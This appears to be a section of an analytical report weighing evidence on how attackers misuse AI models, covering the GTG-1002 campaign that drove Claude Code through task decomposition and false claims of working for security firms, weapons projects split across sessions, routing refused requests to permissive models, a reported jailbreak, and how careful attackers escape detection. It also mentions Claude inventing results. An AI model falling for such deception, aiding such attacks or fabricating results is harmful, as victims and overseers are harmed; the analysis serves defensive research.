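In the best-known case, which Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

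The group's software broke each intrusion into technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents without revealing the wider purpose. Each task looked legitimate in isolation. The software tracked progress and combined the results across sessions. This is task decomposition, but most of the parts were actions rather than questions.

In the laboratory attacks, an unguarded model usually divides the task, so the guarded model never receives the whole, but GTG-1002 used Claude to coordinate the work as well as to carry out small tasks. A coordinator presumably needs more information about the plan than an agent with one small job, so splitting the task might not have been enough to hide its purpose from Claude.

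Anthropic calls role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part in the attack. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Anthropic's shorter summary of the case first mentions that the attackers split the work into small tasks, then says they told Claude that it worked for such a firm itself. Neither account shows whether splitting the work or lying would have been enough alone.

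The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, which fits the argument for monitoring many queries together. At the peak of the activity, the group's software made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic originally reported thousands per second in the summary and corrected the figure a day after publication.

Outsiders can't check much of this account. Anthropic names no victims and lists no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own records. AI CERTs reports that some unnamed researchers urge caution because there has been little independent validation. MITRE's widely used catalogue of cyberattack methods has an entry attributing the campaign to a "likely" China-linked group, but that entry isn't independent confirmation.

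The lack of outside evidence matters most for the claims about who carried out the attack and how much of the work Claude did. The description of the method is easier to believe, because other attackers in the Talos logs also combined small tasks with false claims of permission. The attack looks less impressive given Anthropic's report that Claude sometimes invented results or claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check what it told them.

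### Deliberate splitting and ordinary piecemeal work

People split large tasks into smaller ones even when nobody is trying to stop them. A customer might ask a bakery's chatbot for its lemon cake recipe, be refused, and then ask about the ingredients and baking time in separate conversations. That sequence suggests an attempt to get around the refusal. Without the first request, the same questions could come from someone who is curious or has an allergy. Either customer might end up with the recipe, so intent matters less for preventing harm than for estimating how often people use task splitting as an attack.

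Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) makes the strongest claims of deliberate splitting. It describes four operations that used Claude to develop software for weapons, and says that they split their work across many sessions to conceal what they were building. One, a group in Yemen, worked on guidance software for rockets and missiles, and also hid its goals and the products that the software was for. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

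In other cases from the same report, attackers divided the work for more ordinary reasons. A Chinese-speaking espionage group had a lead agent assign reconnaissance tasks to many other agents, which worked in parallel. Programmers use the same arrangement for legitimate projects because it is faster. It may also hide the purpose from each agent, but the arrangement alone isn't evidence that the group intended this.

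Some harmful projects already consist of harmless-looking parts, so the user doesn't have to split them. A company that ran fake dating apps used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people in separate conversations with at least 25,000 users. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and according to Anthropic, no exchange revealed the payments or the deception. A Russian buyer who used Claude to get around European trade controls asked for help with price requests, tender documents and supplier searches, most of which would look routine in any purchasing department.

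The Las Vegas explosion of January 2025 is a weaker example of deliberate decomposition. The attacker detonated a bomb in a vehicle outside a hotel, leaving one person dead and seven injured. Brown and colleagues, who built the BSD questions, introduce their work on decomposition with this case. They quote press reports that the attacker had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

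These questions look like a task split into parts, but that account doesn't indicate that the attacker was trying to avoid a safeguard. It mentions no refused request and no plan to keep the questions apart. Someone could have typed the same questions into a search engine as they came up. The account also doesn't establish how much the answers helped.

Brown and colleagues give a second example, in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models to write cover letters and answer interview questions. Here too, the parts are the normal stages of a job application. They describe such attacks as common in practice. This is plausible if they mean harmful projects carried out through harmless-looking requests, but there is much less evidence about how often people split a task to avoid a refusal.

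### Suffixes and other bypasses

The Talos logs and the GTG-1002 report contain no confirmed criminal use of an optimised suffix. A GCG suffix would stand out in a prompt log, and Cisco Talos would probably have counted it as a sophisticated technique. An investigator could more easily overlook a fluent suffix, such as one from AdvPrompter or GASP.

Attackers also have little reason to search for a suffix that transfers to a commercial model. Those in the logs frequently got what they wanted with a one-sentence lie. An attacker who can run an open model can also choose one that doesn't refuse. One attacker in the logs failed to persuade a guarded model and switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly.

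The September report describes one automated search for prompts that get around a safeguard. An AI lab that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning sent it more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make it reveal that reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. The method resembles automated jailbreaking, but Anthropic doesn't describe these techniques as suffixes, and the lab wanted training data, not answers to harmful requests.

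In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for everyone to comply. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic says that the government's letter gave no details, but that the company understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, so this prominent bypass seems to have involved neither suffixes nor splitting.

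Anthropic called this a narrow jailbreak. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. If that is accurate, the suspension shows that a government may act on a limited bypass, not that Fable 5's safeguards had failed broadly. But Anthropic was contesting the order, so its description can't settle how serious the bypass was.

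### Misuse that investigators don't find

Both kinds of record leave out successful attackers who were careful. The Cisco Talos logs come from people who accidentally exposed their files, although some of them were skilled. Unlike a company's report, the logs can include activity that no AI company noticed. The logs are also incomplete. In one case, Talos recovered an attacker's instructions to the model and the resulting tools but no conversation. In another, it had conversations but couldn't connect them to the creation of the attacker's main tool.

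Company reports depend on what the company detects, so they probably make decomposition look less common than it is. Cases that come to light tend to have some suspicious feature besides the requests themselves. GTG-1002, for example, sent thousands of requests at a speed no person could match. Someone who asked 20 careful questions over a month would be much harder to notice.

Suffixes could be missing from the records for a different reason. An attacker can run the search on private hardware, where no AI company can observe it, and send only the finished prompt to a commercial model. If the target is an open model, the company that made it never receives the prompt. The Talos logs came mostly from tools that use commercial models, so they would contain little evidence of attacks on open ones either.

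Each company also sees only the part of an attacker's activity that involves its own models. Anthropic describes a platform for virologists that used Claude where it could and sent a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. This resembles the combination of guarded and unguarded models that Jones and colleagues tested in the laboratory. Anthropic could investigate the requests that reached Claude but had to rely on other evidence, such as the platform's code, to learn about the rest.

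Larger datasets have similar limits. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts whose activity was known well enough to classify, so the sample doesn't represent all banned accounts or all misuse. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

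The study also doesn't measure how people get past a model's refusals. Guru and colleagues classified the accounts with MITRE's catalogue of what attackers do to their victims' computer systems. They found "defence evasion" in 84% of accounts, but this category covers activities such as hiding malicious code from security software. The figure is not a rate of jailbreaking, and it doesn't separate attackers who split their tasks from those who asked openly.

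To calculate a success rate for task decomposition, researchers would also need to know how many people tried it and failed. An attacker who gives up after a few refusals may never attract an investigation. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them as the most notable and novel. The cases are good evidence that some attackers split their work to avoid safeguards, but researchers can't use them to estimate how many do or how often it works.
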